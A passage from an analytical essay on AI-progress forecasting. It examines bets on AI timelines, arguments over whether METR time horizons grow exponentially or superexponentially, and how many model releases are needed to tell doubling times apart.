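| 20% | 58% | 65% | 80% |
| 50% | 6% | 29% | 50% |

*(Chance that at most one of the seven events occurs.)*

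In the second row, the fair payout to someone betting on slow progress falls from 15:1 to about 2.5:1, even though each event's probability is unchanged. Correlation helps the bettor because the events now tend to occur together, and the bettor loses no more if seven occur than if two do. Correlation hurts the bettor when each event is very unlikely. If each has a 2% chance, the chance of two or more is 0.8% when the events are independent and 2% when they always occur together.

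A forecaster's own mistakes can create the same kind of correlation. Barnett had misjudged several of the benchmarks because he had not examined them closely. Once he discovered this about MATH, he had reason to doubt his other estimates too, even though MATH has no direct connection to the price of a training run.

Bundling related conditions can still be useful. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, by Remmelt and Marcus, defined a crash as very low revenue in at least two of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia's data-centre business. One company can collapse for its own reasons, so requiring two makes the bet more likely to measure the whole market. Barnett and Besiroglu could still win if one of their listed events occurred, which similarly protected them against one badly chosen threshold, but not against several.

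### Money tied up until 2030

Helm-Burger stood to gain $500 on a $1,500 stake after nearly eight years. If he set the money aside for that long, his expected return was 3.8% a year if he was certain to win and 2.4% if he was 90% confident. One commenter pointed out that an index fund would probably do better. *Long Bets by Confidence Level* similarly compares betting on Long Bets, a site for long-term wagers, with putting the money in a donor-advised fund (an investment account for charitable giving). By its calculation, someone 60% sure of winning breaks even on a six-year bet and does worse than the fund on a longer one.

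People who expect a catastrophe have a further reason to refuse to bet, since their winnings would be worthless to them if they were right. The economist Bryan Caplan avoided this problem in a separate bet with Yudkowsky by paying him at the start. Yudkowsky owes Caplan the payout if the world survives to 2030.

Barnett and Besiroglu offered another remedy, a series of two-year contracts. Besiroglu's *Tamay's Shortform* (2022) had described the procedure on which they are based. At the end of each period, both bettors report their current odds to an intermediary, and either can then leave the bet. The payout depends on how far the average of the two reports has moved from the original odds. Suppose each side stakes $500 at even odds, and after two years they report 90% and 70%. The average is 80%, so the side that bet on the event could leave with $800 of the $1,000, a profit of $300.

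Both bettors have a motive to misreport their odds. To deter this, Besiroglu proposed requiring them to accept sizeable follow-up bets, on either side, at the odds they report. A commenter objected that money could still change hands without anyone learning anything, because if one person had accepted odds far from their real credence, reporting that credence later would pull the average towards it. Barnett and Besiroglu settled early by conceding, which was simpler but relied on the losing side volunteering to concede.

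### What Barnett said he learned

Barnett wrote that he was shocked by his poor reasoning on every event except the robot. His clearest mistake was on training runs. The computing used in the largest runs had been doubling every six months, and he calculated that they would easily lose the prediction if this continued for another 3.5 years. Seven doublings would multiply the computing used by 128. Even if the price of computing fell by 30% a year, costs would rise about 37-fold, so if the largest runs cost $27 million at the start, they would cost $1 billion by the end.

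Barnett also found that a bet about timelines is very hard to write well. One reader argued that Britain's plan to spend £900 million on a supercomputer might meet the training-run condition, and Barnett had to explain that the $1 billion referred to a single training run, not the machine. He cited the prospect of people declaring victory early for years as a reason to concede.

In *Updating my AI timelines*, from December 2022, he moved his median date for transformative AI from about 2070 to 2047. Because of ChatGPT, he now thought long chains of reasoning were less of a barrier for language models, though he attributed this change to his earlier ignorance rather than to a new capability. He had also underestimated how quickly companies might increase their training budgets.

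After Barnett conceded, a reader told him that he should now accept the claim he had bet against, that extremely dangerous AI was three to seven years away. Barnett refused. His median forecast for AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, but he still expected regulation and other setbacks to delay a transformation of human life. The bet had tested forecasts of exam performance much more directly than forecasts of that transformation.

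Besiroglu later took the other side of a similar wager. In a statement reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026), the mathematician Daniel Litt says he bet Besiroglu in March 2025 that by 2030 AI would not autonomously write papers as good as the best few of 2025 at a cost comparable to that of human experts. Litt gave him odds of 3 to 1, but by February 2026 Litt expected to lose.

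## Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast that time horizons would speed up

Barnett and Besiroglu had in effect bet on a slowdown. In March 2025 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo predicted that growth in METR's new time horizon measure would speed up. In a LessWrong comment on Kwa and colleagues' graph, he said he expected superexponential growth, for example with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last. He and another forecaster, Eli Lifland, had calculated that this would lead to AGI in 2028. In April their group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI progress through 2027, along with a superexponential curve for time horizons.

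By November 2026 time horizons were doubling about twice as fast as in METR's original trend, so Kokotajlo was right that they would speed up. It is much less clear whether each doubling takes less time than the one before, because a single change to a faster, steady pace fits the measurements about equally well.

### Why each doubling might take less time

Kokotajlo's first argument was about very long tasks. If an AI could reliably do work that takes professionals ten years, then on a steady exponential trend it would need four more doublings, and perhaps two more years, before it could do work that takes them 160 years. Kokotajlo found this implausible. He thought that at some point AI would jump to doing tasks of any length as well as people do. An exponential trend can't produce that jump, because the time horizon it predicts is always finite.

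His second argument was about skills. An AI that succeeds at tasks up to some length and fails at longer ones must lack a skill that the longer ones require. Kokotajlo imagined sorting the missing skills by the task length at which each starts to matter. He expected a great many at short lengths, fewer at medium lengths, and very few at long lengths, with none beyond around a few years. Going from one-day tasks to ten-day tasks would then take fewer new skills than going from six-minute tasks to one-hour tasks, so if an AI learned skills at a constant rate, its time horizon would grow faster and faster.

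The 10% figure follows if each doubling requires 10% fewer new skills than the last. Suppose the first doubling requires 70 skills and the AI learns 10 a month. That doubling takes 7 months, the next requires 63 skills and takes 6.3 months, and so on. All the doublings together require only 700 skills, which the AI would learn in 70 months.

In Kokotajlo's forecast, this acceleration would happen even if AI did nothing to speed up AI research. He treated any such speedup as a separate influence, along with a likely slowdown once computing and data became too expensive to keep scaling up.

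### Objections to the two arguments

Thomas Kwa, a lead author of METR's paper, basically agreed with Kokotajlo. He said METR had left out this kind of forecast because it was too speculative for an academic paper. Nobody could say whether each doubling should be 10% or 20% shorter than the last without relying heavily on priors (beliefs held before seeing the data). If the first doubling takes seven months, the predicted time horizon becomes infinite after 70 months at 10% and after 35 months at 20%.

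The same problem affected the AI Futures Project's later forecasting model. METR (2026) wrote that there was a good argument for time horizons eventually growing superexponentially, but that the model was highly sensitive to the exact form of that growth, on which there was little data. A reader who set the model to ordinary exponential growth found that the forecast date for fully automated coding moved later, to 2042.

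Other commenters objected that advanced skills might take longer to learn because examples of them are scarcer, in which case the AI would not learn at a constant rate. They also objected that skills come in degrees, so an AI might improve gradually at everything instead of running out of things to learn. Kokotajlo accepted that skills come in degrees but didn't think it changed the analysis much.

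Human experience gives the skills argument some support. Employers often use a week-long trial to choose people for jobs that last years, which works because someone who does well for a week usually keeps doing well. But AI systems can already pass many such trials without being able to do the jobs, so the pattern may not hold for them.

The argument about very long tasks depends on what a time horizon means. Kokotajlo distinguished two definitions in a reply to another commenter. If the horizon is the longest task that an AI does as well as a professional, an AI that beats professionals at everything has an infinite horizon by definition. The horizon could instead keep growing smoothly for a billion years if it is the longest task the AI can do at all. METR's definition is closer to the second, because it requires a fixed success rate.

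One commenter used chess to illustrate the problem. Suppose researchers had measured chess programs by how long a grandmaster would need to think per move to beat them. That time would have risen steadily and then gone to infinity shortly after Deep Blue beat the world champion, even though the programs' play made no such jump. On this view, an infinite time horizon would mean that humans were no longer a useful yardstick.

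METR's method also gives strange results for very long tasks, because it counts only successful human attempts. Andrew Wiles took about seven years to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, but most mathematicians could not have proved it in a lifetime. An AI that succeeded at half of such tasks might already outperform people, even though its horizon was finite.

The commenter who gave the example of Fermat's Last Theorem also made probably the best objection to using the first argument as a reason for shorter timelines. Kokotajlo had reasoned that AGI requires an infinite horizon and that AGI will arrive, so horizon growth must speed up. But someone who previously thought a horizon of a few months would be enough for AGI has now learned that AI must get further than that, which should make their forecast later, if it changes it at all. Only the skills argument gives an independent reason to expect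 faster progress.

Horizons measured relative to people can be very unstable. A later attempt defined the horizon as the task length at which an AI's success rate falls below that of METR's human testers. For Claude Opus 4.5, this was 444 billion minutes, or more than 800,000 years. The estimate fell to 36 minutes under the assumption that better-motivated testers would have done about twice as well on the longest tasks. The AI and human success curves had nearly the same slope, so a small change in either one moved their crossing point a long way.

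### The arithmetic of a 10% speed-up

If the first doubling takes $d$ months and each later one takes 10% less time, the first $n$ doublings take

$$d\,(1 + 0.9 + \dots + 0.9^{\,n-1}) = 10d\,(1 - 0.9^n)$$

With $d$ at 7 months, three doublings take 19.0 months instead of 21, and five take 28.7 instead of 35. However large $n$ gets, the total never exceeds 70 months. Solving for the horizon $H$ after $t$ months gives

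$$H(t) = H_0\left(1 - \frac{t}{70}\right)^{-6.6}$$

where $H_0$ is the starting horizon. The exponent is $\ln 2/\ln 0.9$. Starting from one hour, the two curves compare as follows:

| Months | Doubling every 7 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3.3 hours | 3.4 hours |
| 24 | 11 hours | 16 hours |
| 36 | 35 hours | 116 hours |
| 48 | 116 hours | 2,028 hours |

After one year the curves differ by 5%, far less than the error in any single measurement. Suppose two forecasters use these curves as their medians, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 log units, as in the earlier worked example. If the result fell exactly on the superexponential curve, the forecaster who used that curve would outscore the other by less than 0.01 bits after one year, 0.4 bits after two and 4 bits after three.

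Kokotajlo's comment did not give the length of the first doubling, and seven months is only one possibility. If each doubling since 2019 had been 10% shorter than the last, and doublings had averaged seven months up to early 2025, the next one would have taken about 3.7 months. The curve would then have reached infinity in early 2028, which agrees with the date he and Lifland calculated.

The data available in March 2025 could test only one of these two versions. If doublings had been shortening since 2019, the horizon in early 2022 should have been about 2.5 times lower than on a straight trend line, which is a fairly large gap. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the models up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, a type of curve that also goes to infinity at a fixed date. This doesn't rule out every superexponential curve, because a hyperbola can bend sharply or gently. If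 the shortening was only about to begin, the earlier data could not be evidence for or against it.

A later reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fitted several growth curves jointly with the difficulty of METR's tasks. The curves gave very different forecasts despite matching closely over the past, and they predicted results left out of the fit almost equally well. More data therefore did not immediately settle whether time horizons were speeding up.

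### Jacob Hilton's case against a superexponential fit

After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, argued that a superexponential fit to METR's measurements should get no more than about 5% weight. He thought superexponential growth was fairly likely eventually, once AI sped up AI research, and he accepted that progress might be faster in the next few years than in the last few. But he objected to extrapolating the rate at which the trend had recently steepened.

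Hilton thought the steepening had a temporary cause. The newest models were reasoning models, which companies train with reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful answers. Companies had started with little computing for this training and could increase it very quickly. Once it used about as much computing as older kinds of training, its growth would have to slow to a rate similar to theirs, and the trend should flatten. Another new technique might cause another burst of progress, but the shape of one burst doesn't show how often bursts occur.

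He also gave a theoretical reason to expect time horizons to grow exponentially. When a task takes twice as long, an AI in training gets feedback half as often, so learning the task should take about twice as much computing power. If computing power grows exponentially, the time horizon should too.

Hilton was unconvinced that any general skill lets people handle projects of arbitrary length. A project that takes ten million years of human work seemed harder to him than ten projects of a million years each, because somebody has to combine the ten results.

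A member of the AI 2027 forecasting team replied that they mostly agreed about the data. The team had originally given exponential and superexponential growth equal weight, and its reasons for expecting superexponential growth were mainly conceptual. The team member found it very unintuitive that extending the time horizon from one million to ten million years should take as much additional computing as extending it from one hour to ten. Hilton's 5% limited how much the existing data could support the forecast, but the team's confidence came from the skills argument. Hilton and the team had different intuitions about that argument and no way to test them.

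The two made more progress on infinite horizons. Hilton pointed out that an infinite horizon requires perfect reliability. Suppose an AI succeeds at 99% of million-year tasks, and a longer task is a series of them. It would succeed at 69 in a row about half the time, so its 50% horizon would be 69 million years, which is still finite. The team member called this the main argument against the curve reaching infinity at a fixed date, though it still seemed odd that an extremely intelligent system would almost always fail at some task length.

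Nobody in the discussion offered to bet on the fit. Hilton instead gave a forecasting rule that he expected to beat a superexponential curve. The rule predicts one year ahead by extending the trend of the past year, and five years ahead by extending the trend of the past five.

A short-term bet between a constant doubling time and a shrinking one would have been nearly useless, because the two forecasts barely differed at first. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that horizons were doubling every 135 days that year. Extending that pace from GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes gives 5.8 hours for February 2026. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the forecast is 5.9 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, was about 12 hours, so both forecasts were too low by about half and the result favored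 neither. By August 2027 they would differ by a factor of about four.

In 2026 Hilton wrote that mathematics might provide evidence against his own view. He quoted the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who had noticed that each year AI could solve problems that take human mathematicians about ten times longer than those it could solve the year before. It had gone from grade-school problems, which take five seconds, to an Olympiad problem in 2025, which takes about 100 minutes. At that rate, AI would have reached 15-hour problems in 2026. Brown did not expect it to solve a Millennium Prize problem before perhaps 2028, but it solved one in 2026.

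Hilton wrote that a careful study confirming this acceleration would be substantial evidence against his argument, because it would undermine his assumption that how hard a task is for AI to learn is roughly proportional to how long it takes humans. But news of solved problems is a biased sample, because people hear about the problem AI solved and not about similar ones it tried and failed to solve. He also noted that Epoch AI's mathematics index had not accelerated over the same period.

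### The exchange under AI 2027

In the LessWrong comments on *AI 2027*, a sceptic predicted no superhuman AI engineers before 2030. Kokotajlo expected superhuman AI coders by then, and gave a 50% chance of them by mid-2028. He asked for a disagreement that would resolve before 2027, and suggested the question of whether time horizons on the best version of METR's benchmark would be levelling off a year later or would have grown at least fourfold.

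The sceptic expected time horizons to level off. They were more confident that horizons would not grow 16-fold in two years, because a four-hour programming task did not seem very different from a one-hour one. Kokotajlo said his timelines would lengthen significantly if horizons failed to keep up with METR's trend. The sceptic said they would become very worried that AGI was near if the trend continued.

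This exchange met several of the conditions for a good advance prediction. It specified a measure and a deadline, allowed for changes to the task suite, and recorded in advance what each person would conclude. But neither gave a probability for the fourfold increase, and their answers didn't cover a twofold or threefold increase.

Kokotajlo was right on both thresholds. The best horizon when he made the forecast was about an hour. According to Cotra, Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours, and METR published its result in December 2025, four months before the deadline for a fourfold increase. Even the low end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6, 5.3 hours, is more than a fourfold increase. Faisal's article on METR's November 2026 results reported that AI could do about a week's worth of human work, so the 16-fold increase also came at least five months early.

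The sceptic had already conceded, after METR's results for OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, that the trend might hold. Another sceptical post from 2025, *Reactions to METR task length paper are insane*, criticised the use of METR's graph to support short timelines. In 2026 its author added a note saying "It looks like I was wrong!"

But these results don't show that growth was superexponential, because neither threshold could distinguish a fast exponential curve from a superexponential one. Fourfold growth in a year requires a doubling every six months, and both curves in the table above grow more slowly than that. Horizons passed the threshold because they doubled much faster than every seven months from the start, which Kokotajlo's two arguments did not predict.

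A third participant accepted that models might well pass METR's eight-hour tests by the end of 2026, but doubted that such models would reliably do a day of real work when given an engineer's instructions and files. This prediction has held up better than the sceptic's. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November 2026 tests included tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful.

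### AI 2027's curve against the measurements

The AI 2027 team wanted to forecast when a leading company would develop a superhuman coder, an AI that could do any coding task the company's best engineer could, but much faster and more cheaply. One of its methods, described in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, was to extend METR's trend. Kokotajlo said the team had mostly finished writing the scenario before METR published its graph, so the scenario's dates did not come from the graph.

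The team's curve was for 80% time horizons, rather than the 50% horizons that METR usually leads with. In early 2026, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compared the curve with measurements up to the end of 2025 and found an error in the graph the team had originally shared. Measured horizons had advanced at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the same April 2025 model. At 0.66 times the pace, horizons take nine months to rise as far as the curve does in about six.

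The lower figure is the right score for the curve that readers saw, since they could not have known to use a different one. The higher figure is still informative because the team released the model before the data came in. But the team chose this trajectory from those that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027, so the comparison tests only one fast scenario, not the model's full range of forecasts. A good match also gives little support to the superexponential shape, since nine months is too short for the curve to bend much.

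The end of 2026 will be a harder test of the forecast. The trajectory that matched 2025 reaches an 80% horizon of about three work weeks (120 hours) by then. Another trajectory, which the team built by hand in its newer model and also meant to represent AI 2027's pace, reaches about a work year. These differ by a factor of about 17, so anyone who says that time horizons are on track for AI 2027 needs to specify which trajectory they mean.

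Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used ECI scores to estimate the time horizon METR would have measured for the best models on 1 September 2026, and got 26.7 hours at 80% success. If that doubled every 3.6 months, it would reach about 58 hours by the end of the year, half of what the lower trajectory predicts. The comparison is rough because Naam's figure is converted from another index, but it suggests that measured horizons were about one doubling behind that trajectory.

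Naam mainly criticized the curve as a poor guide to real work. He compared it with data that OpenAI and Google had released about how AI performs on their internal tasks. The original AI 2027 curve was more than 100 times higher than the 80% horizons he derived from either company's data. His figures for September imply internal horizons of about 9 to 12 minutes.

This gap supports the third participant's doubts about real work, but it doesn't show that the curve was a bad forecast of METR's measure. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear success criteria, while employees' requests may be vague or impossible. Naam discussed the possible objections that some tasks were impossible and that Anthropic, whose data he mostly lacked, was far ahead of the other two companies.

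### Shorter doublings or one change of pace

Greenblatt's estimates of the doubling time fell from about 210 days historically to 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. This appears to fit Kokotajlo's prediction, though the estimates depend heavily on the tasks used. When METR moved to its new task suite in January 2026, the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. This 21% drop is slightly more than two of Kokotajlo's 10% steps.

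Members of the AI Futures Project lengthened their timelines over 2025, but in April 2026 Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland lowered his to 4.5. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave as one reason that new models had continued the fast trend that began in 2024. A continued trend fits a change of slope followed by steady growth at least as well as it fits doubling times that keep getting shorter.

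The slowdown Hilton expected had not happened by late 2026 either. *METR Time Horizons*, written after the January revision, reported growth of about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. It predicted slower growth in 2026 or 2027 because, as Hilton had also argued, reinforcement learning would come to take up a large share of computing budgets. In November 2026 the doubling time was still about 3.6 months.

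By a rough calculation, the two explanations differ little so far. Suppose the best horizon rose from 1 hour in February 2025 to 40 hours in November 2026. Either a steady doubling time of just under 4 months or a first doubling of 4.9 months, with each later one 10% shorter, would produce this rise.

| Date | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
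| February 2026 | 8.2 hours | 6.3 hours |
| November 2026 | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| November 2027 | 330 hours | 1,600 hours |

Both values for February 2026 are inside the wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6. By November 2027 the curves would differ by a factor of about five, which METR could probably detect if it had enough tasks of that length.

If doubling times do get shorter, the cause might not be the one Kokotajlo proposed. AI has begun to speed up AI research, and Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this speedup is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Hilton also expected this feedback to make growth superexponential eventually. To test the claim that long tasks require few new skills, researchers would have to separate its effect from that of faster research, which they cannot do with a graph of time horizons against dates.

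## Calling a break from one or two models in 2025

Testing Kokotajlo's claim that doublings would keep getting shorter required years of data, but in 2025 other forecasters drew conclusions from each new model. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI on LessWrong, argued in spring that OpenAI's o3 had discredited METR's seven-month trend, and then partly took this back. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, lowered his forecast of very rapid progress when GPT-5 came out in August and raised it again in early 2026. The measurements were so noisy that it would have taken roughly nine releases to distinguish a four-month doubling time from a seven-month one with 95% reliability.

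### o3 and the seven-month line

METR measured o3's time horizon at about an hour and a half when OpenAI released it on 16 April 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released 51 days earlier, had a horizon of just under an hour. In the LessWrong discussion of *METR's preliminary evaluation of o3 and o4-mini*, one participant noted that o3 was above the long-term trend by a statistically significant margin. They guessed that horizons would double every three to four months on well-defined tasks, where companies can easily apply reinforcement learning, and every seven months on more realistic ones. They added that if the recent doubling time of 3.5 months continued, horizons would reach 16 hours in another year and METR's tasks would no longer be able to measure them. METR issued its warning about measurements above 16 hours in May 2026, almost 13 months after o3's release.

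One model above the trend line could not show that growth was superexponential, though another reader had not expected Kokotajlo to be right about it so quickly. In its summer progress report, METR (2025) wrote only that capabilities might recently have advanced faster than the long-term trend.

Ruthenis instead saw a sign of overfitting, meaning that METR's line matched chance features of the old data and would not predict new data. Every model from GPT-2 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet had seemed to fall almost perfectly on the line, but the first model to advance the frontier after its publication did not.

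The supporting calculation imagined that METR had tested o3 when OpenAI announced it in December 2024, four months before releasing it. OpenAI had announced o1 98 days before o3. Since o1 had a horizon of about 40 minutes and o3 about 90, horizons would have appeared to grow 2.25-fold in 98 days, or 5.7-fold in seven months. Ruthenis was writing 135 days after the o3 announcement, by which time that pace implied a best horizon of

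$$1.5 \times 2.25^{135/98} \approx 4.6 \text{ hours}$$

No known model came close. In the imagined world, only the date of METR's test was different, but people would have thought progress was far behind schedule instead of ahead of it. Ruthenis agreed that o3 might be a coincidental outlier, but felt "compelled to make my prediction now" instead of waiting for more releases. The prediction had no number or deadline. It implied that later models would not return to the seven-month line, but Ruthenis didn't say whether they would be above or below it.

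### The replies and the partial withdrawal

Someone involved in METR's analysis replied that the trend uses models' release dates, so METR's testing schedule doesn't affect it. They also said that chance could shift one model's release date by a couple of months, or its horizon by a factor of two. For example, a company might change its release schedule, or a model might work badly with METR's agent software. A company barely at the frontier might release a slight improvement just before the leader releases a large one. These effects average out over many models but can dominate a comparison between two.

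This objection invalidates the December calculation. If each horizon is uncertain by a factor of two in either direction and the errors are independent, the ratio between two horizons is uncertain by a factor of about 2.7. The true change from o1 to o3 could have been anything from a slight decline to a sixfold increase. Another commenter pointed out that the December o3 seemed to be a different model from the one METR tested in April, so an earlier test might not have given the same result.

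Ruthenis then added a note to the original comment that read "inclined to partially unroll this update". After working more with the numbers, Ruthenis had found that o3 was basically on trend if the fit left out GPT-2 and GPT-3. Ruthenis already distrusted those two points, believing the AI industry had changed too much after ChatGPT for them to belong to the same pattern. Across the remaining models, horizons doubled about every 130 days.

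This replaced one claim about a break with another. Starting the trend with GPT-3.5 instead of in 2019 makes o3 ordinary rather than surprisingly good, but it also means that progress had already been much faster than the seven-month doubling trend for at least two years. The faster slope may partly reflect the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found in METR's scale between 2 and 30 minutes.

Still, the 130-day trend did well. Extended from o3's hour and a half, it gives 34 hours for November 2026, while the seven-month trend gives 10. METR's results at that point implied roughly a 40-hour week. Ruthenis had offered the faster trend as a better description of past models and never said it would continue, so the trend should not be credited as a forecast.

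### Greenblatt's forecast for GPT-5

Early in 2025, Greenblatt saw a reasonable case for very fast progress, because companies could quickly scale up reinforcement learning and larger training runs might start to succeed after earlier ones had gone wrong. He later wrote that, in that case, horizons might have reached eight hours by August. He had put "a decent amount of weight" on this possibility but gave no probability, so nobody can score the forecast.

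Shortly before GPT-5's release, he made a more precise forecast, with a median horizon of 2.75 hours. He started from o3's 1.5 hours and assumed a four-month doubling time, which gave 3 hours. He then lowered this slightly because early reports about GPT-5 and the results for Claude Opus 4 were somewhat disappointing. He thought a horizon of more than six hours, which would have meant very fast progress, was plausible but unlikely. He added that a disappointing result would be harder to recognise than an impressive one, because a 2-hour horizon is hard to tell from a 3-hour one.

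METR measured GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, 17% below Greenblatt's median forecast. One reader pointed out that excluding spurious failures would raise the result to 2 hours 41 minutes, almost exactly what Greenblatt had forecast. Another thought GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes was strong evidence against AI 2027's curve.

In January 2026, METR re-estimated both models with its larger task suite. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised o3 by 29% and GPT-5 by 55%. The two models came out just under four months apart, so the old and new estimates can be compared with what each doubling time would have predicted for GPT-5:

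| Task suite | o3 | GPT-5, doubling every 7 months | GPT-5, doubling every 4 months | GPT-5 as measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94 min | 136 min | 179 min | 138 min |
| January 2026 | 121 min | 175 min | 230 min | 214 min |

On the original suite, GPT-5's time horizon was within two minutes of the slow prediction. On the new suite it was closer to the fast prediction, and it moved from 17% below Greenblatt's median to 30% above it. But neither pair of measurements is strong evidence. If each measurement has a typical error of half a doubling, the original pair favours a seven-month doubling time by only 0.2 bits, and the revised pair favours a four-month one by 0.1 bits.

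Greenblatt's first draft gave a median of 3.5 hours for GPT-5 because he had misremembered o3's horizon as 2 hours. He corrected this before the release. The new estimates, 2.0 hours for o3 and 3.6 hours for GPT-5, are close to his original figures.

### What Greenblatt changed his mind about

In an assessment published on 20 August, Greenblatt estimated a doubling time of 135 days so far in 2025, compared with 210 days historically. He concluded that progress had been perhaps 50% faster than usual, though well short of the eight-hour case. He thought the data were also consistent with a one-time jump when o3 came out, followed by growth closer to the historical rate.

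His estimate for 2025 counted o3 as a 2025 model because he used public release dates. Ruthenis's complaint about dates therefore has some merit, since o3's results were announced in 2024 and counting them there would make 2025 look slower. The case for a one-time bump also depended on the original measurements. Growth from o3 to GPT-5 implied a doubling time of 204 days on the old suite, close to the historical rate, but 137 days on the new one. In early 2026, a commenter on *METR Time Horizons* still saw a bump in the 80% horizons, which seemed to stagnate after GPT-4, rise quickly until o3 and then return to their earlier slope.

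Greenblatt now expected horizons to double about every 170 days for the next two years. He lowered his probability that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from 50% to 45%. He thought AI would probably need an 80% horizon of a month by the start of 2028 to meet the earlier date, which required doublings every 96 days. He gave that about a 25% chance.

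The drop from 25% to 15% cuts the odds almost in half, so he treated the evidence from 2025 as worth a little under one bit. A reader asked whether he was overreacting to GPT-5, which OpenAI might have designed to be cheap rather than as capable as possible. He replied on Redwood Research's blog that most of the update had come from earlier in the year and that GPT-5 had only prompted him to write it up. In July he had already noted that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 fell short of what the fast case implied, and that OpenAI had released nothing substantially better than o3 at software engineering.

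His conclusion about the eight-hour case was sensible. The original 95% interval for GPT-5 ended at 4.7 hours, and even the revised one only just reaches 8. But he also forecast 170-day doublings, and that forecast has done badly so far. Starting from GPT-5's original horizon, it implies about 45 hours in August 2027. METR's results were close to that nine months earlier, in November 2026.

### The opposite revision in 2026

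In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026; "SWE" stands for software engineering), Greenblatt almost doubled his probability of full automation by the end of 2028, to a little below 30%, perhaps 26%. He had given almost the same probability at the start of 2025, when that deadline was over a year further away.

Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 had both exceeded his expectations, but he saw little reason to change his forecast, since some models are bound to be larger improvements than others. He changed it after Claude Opus 4.6 did too. He now estimated the doubling time in 2025 at roughly 3.5 months, or about 107 days, down from his August estimate of 135 days.

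Much of his new evidence came from outside METR's tests. He had got models to complete what looked like 3 to 12 months of human work on large programming projects, using software that coordinated several AI agents and an hour or two of written guidance. These projects were easy to check, so the agents could write tests, find their own mistakes and keep going. He estimated that horizons on such tasks, if they required no new ideas, were about 20 times as long as on METR's suite, compared with the factor of about 4 he had expected.

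He also reported evidence in the other direction. The models had poor judgment about which ideas to pursue, and he thought this was improving much more slowly than their ability to act as agents. On a difficult AI research task, they made only a few days' to a little over a week's worth of progress. He said his probabilities were unstable on reflection, and he had moved moderately towards longer timelines in the preceding week.

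Reversing a forecast doesn't show that either revision was wrong, because new evidence can point the other way. The 2026 revision drew on broader evidence, including two rounds of surprising models and direct experience of much longer tasks. In August 2025, Greenblatt relied more on the METR trend. A reader of Greenblatt's post warned then that METR's horizons were only one data set and might not imply what people thought.

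### How many releases it takes

Comparing adjacent models can be misleading, as it was in late 2025. In November, METR measured a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and called it on-trend. The increase over GPT-5, from three and a half months earlier, implied a doubling time of 14 months. A month later, METR published a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR could reasonably call the November result on-trend because the interval for that result ran from 75 to 350 minutes, which was consistent with almost any trend under discussion.

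A simple calculation shows roughly how much data a forecaster needs. Suppose a new model sets a record every two months, about the rate between o3 and Claude Opus 4.6. Horizons double either every four months or every seven, and the forecaster thinks the two equally likely. The forecaster fits a straight line to the base-2 logarithms of the horizons and chooses the doubling time whose slope is closer to that of the fitted line.

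The two slopes differ by $1/4 - 1/7 = 0.107$ doublings a month. If each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of $s$ doublings, the chance of choosing correctly after $n$ releases is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\left(\frac{0.107}{2s}\sqrt{\frac{n(n^2-1)}{3}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. The square root grows quickly with $n$ because each new release adds a point and also lengthens the period over which the trends diverge.

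A realistic value for $s$ is about 0.5, which gives a 95% range of a factor of two in each direction. In a January 2026 post on the limitations of time horizons, METR said that its error bars had historically been about that wide, and that they were wider for recent models but somewhat narrower for comparisons between models. For Claude Opus 4.5, the post's author had "no idea" whether the true horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The table therefore includes a smaller and a larger error as well:

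| Releases | Months from first to last | Error of 1.4× either way | Error of 2× either way | Error of 4× either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 62% | 56% | 53% |
| 3 | 4 | 73% | 62% | 56% |
| 4 | 6 | 83% | 68% | 59% |
| 6 | 10 | 96% | 81% | 67% |
| 9 | 16 | over 99% | 95% | 80% |
| 12 | 22 | over 99% | over 99% | 90% |

*(Chance of correctly choosing between a four-month and a seven-month doubling time.)*

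With two releases and typical noise, the forecaster is right 56% of the time, barely better than chance. Reaching 95% accuracy takes nine releases over 16 months. A forecaster who already knew exactly where the old trend stood would be right 94% of the time after five new releases in ten months. In spring 2025, another forecaster said that if the trend was already accelerating, this would be clear by the summer, but three or four releases could not have made it clear.

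The calculation optimistically assumes that errors are independent and average out. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its January 2026 suite that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. If those estimates are systematically too high or too low, they distort the trend for every strong model, and more releases won't correct it. METR also considers its choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty, often a factor of two in each direction.

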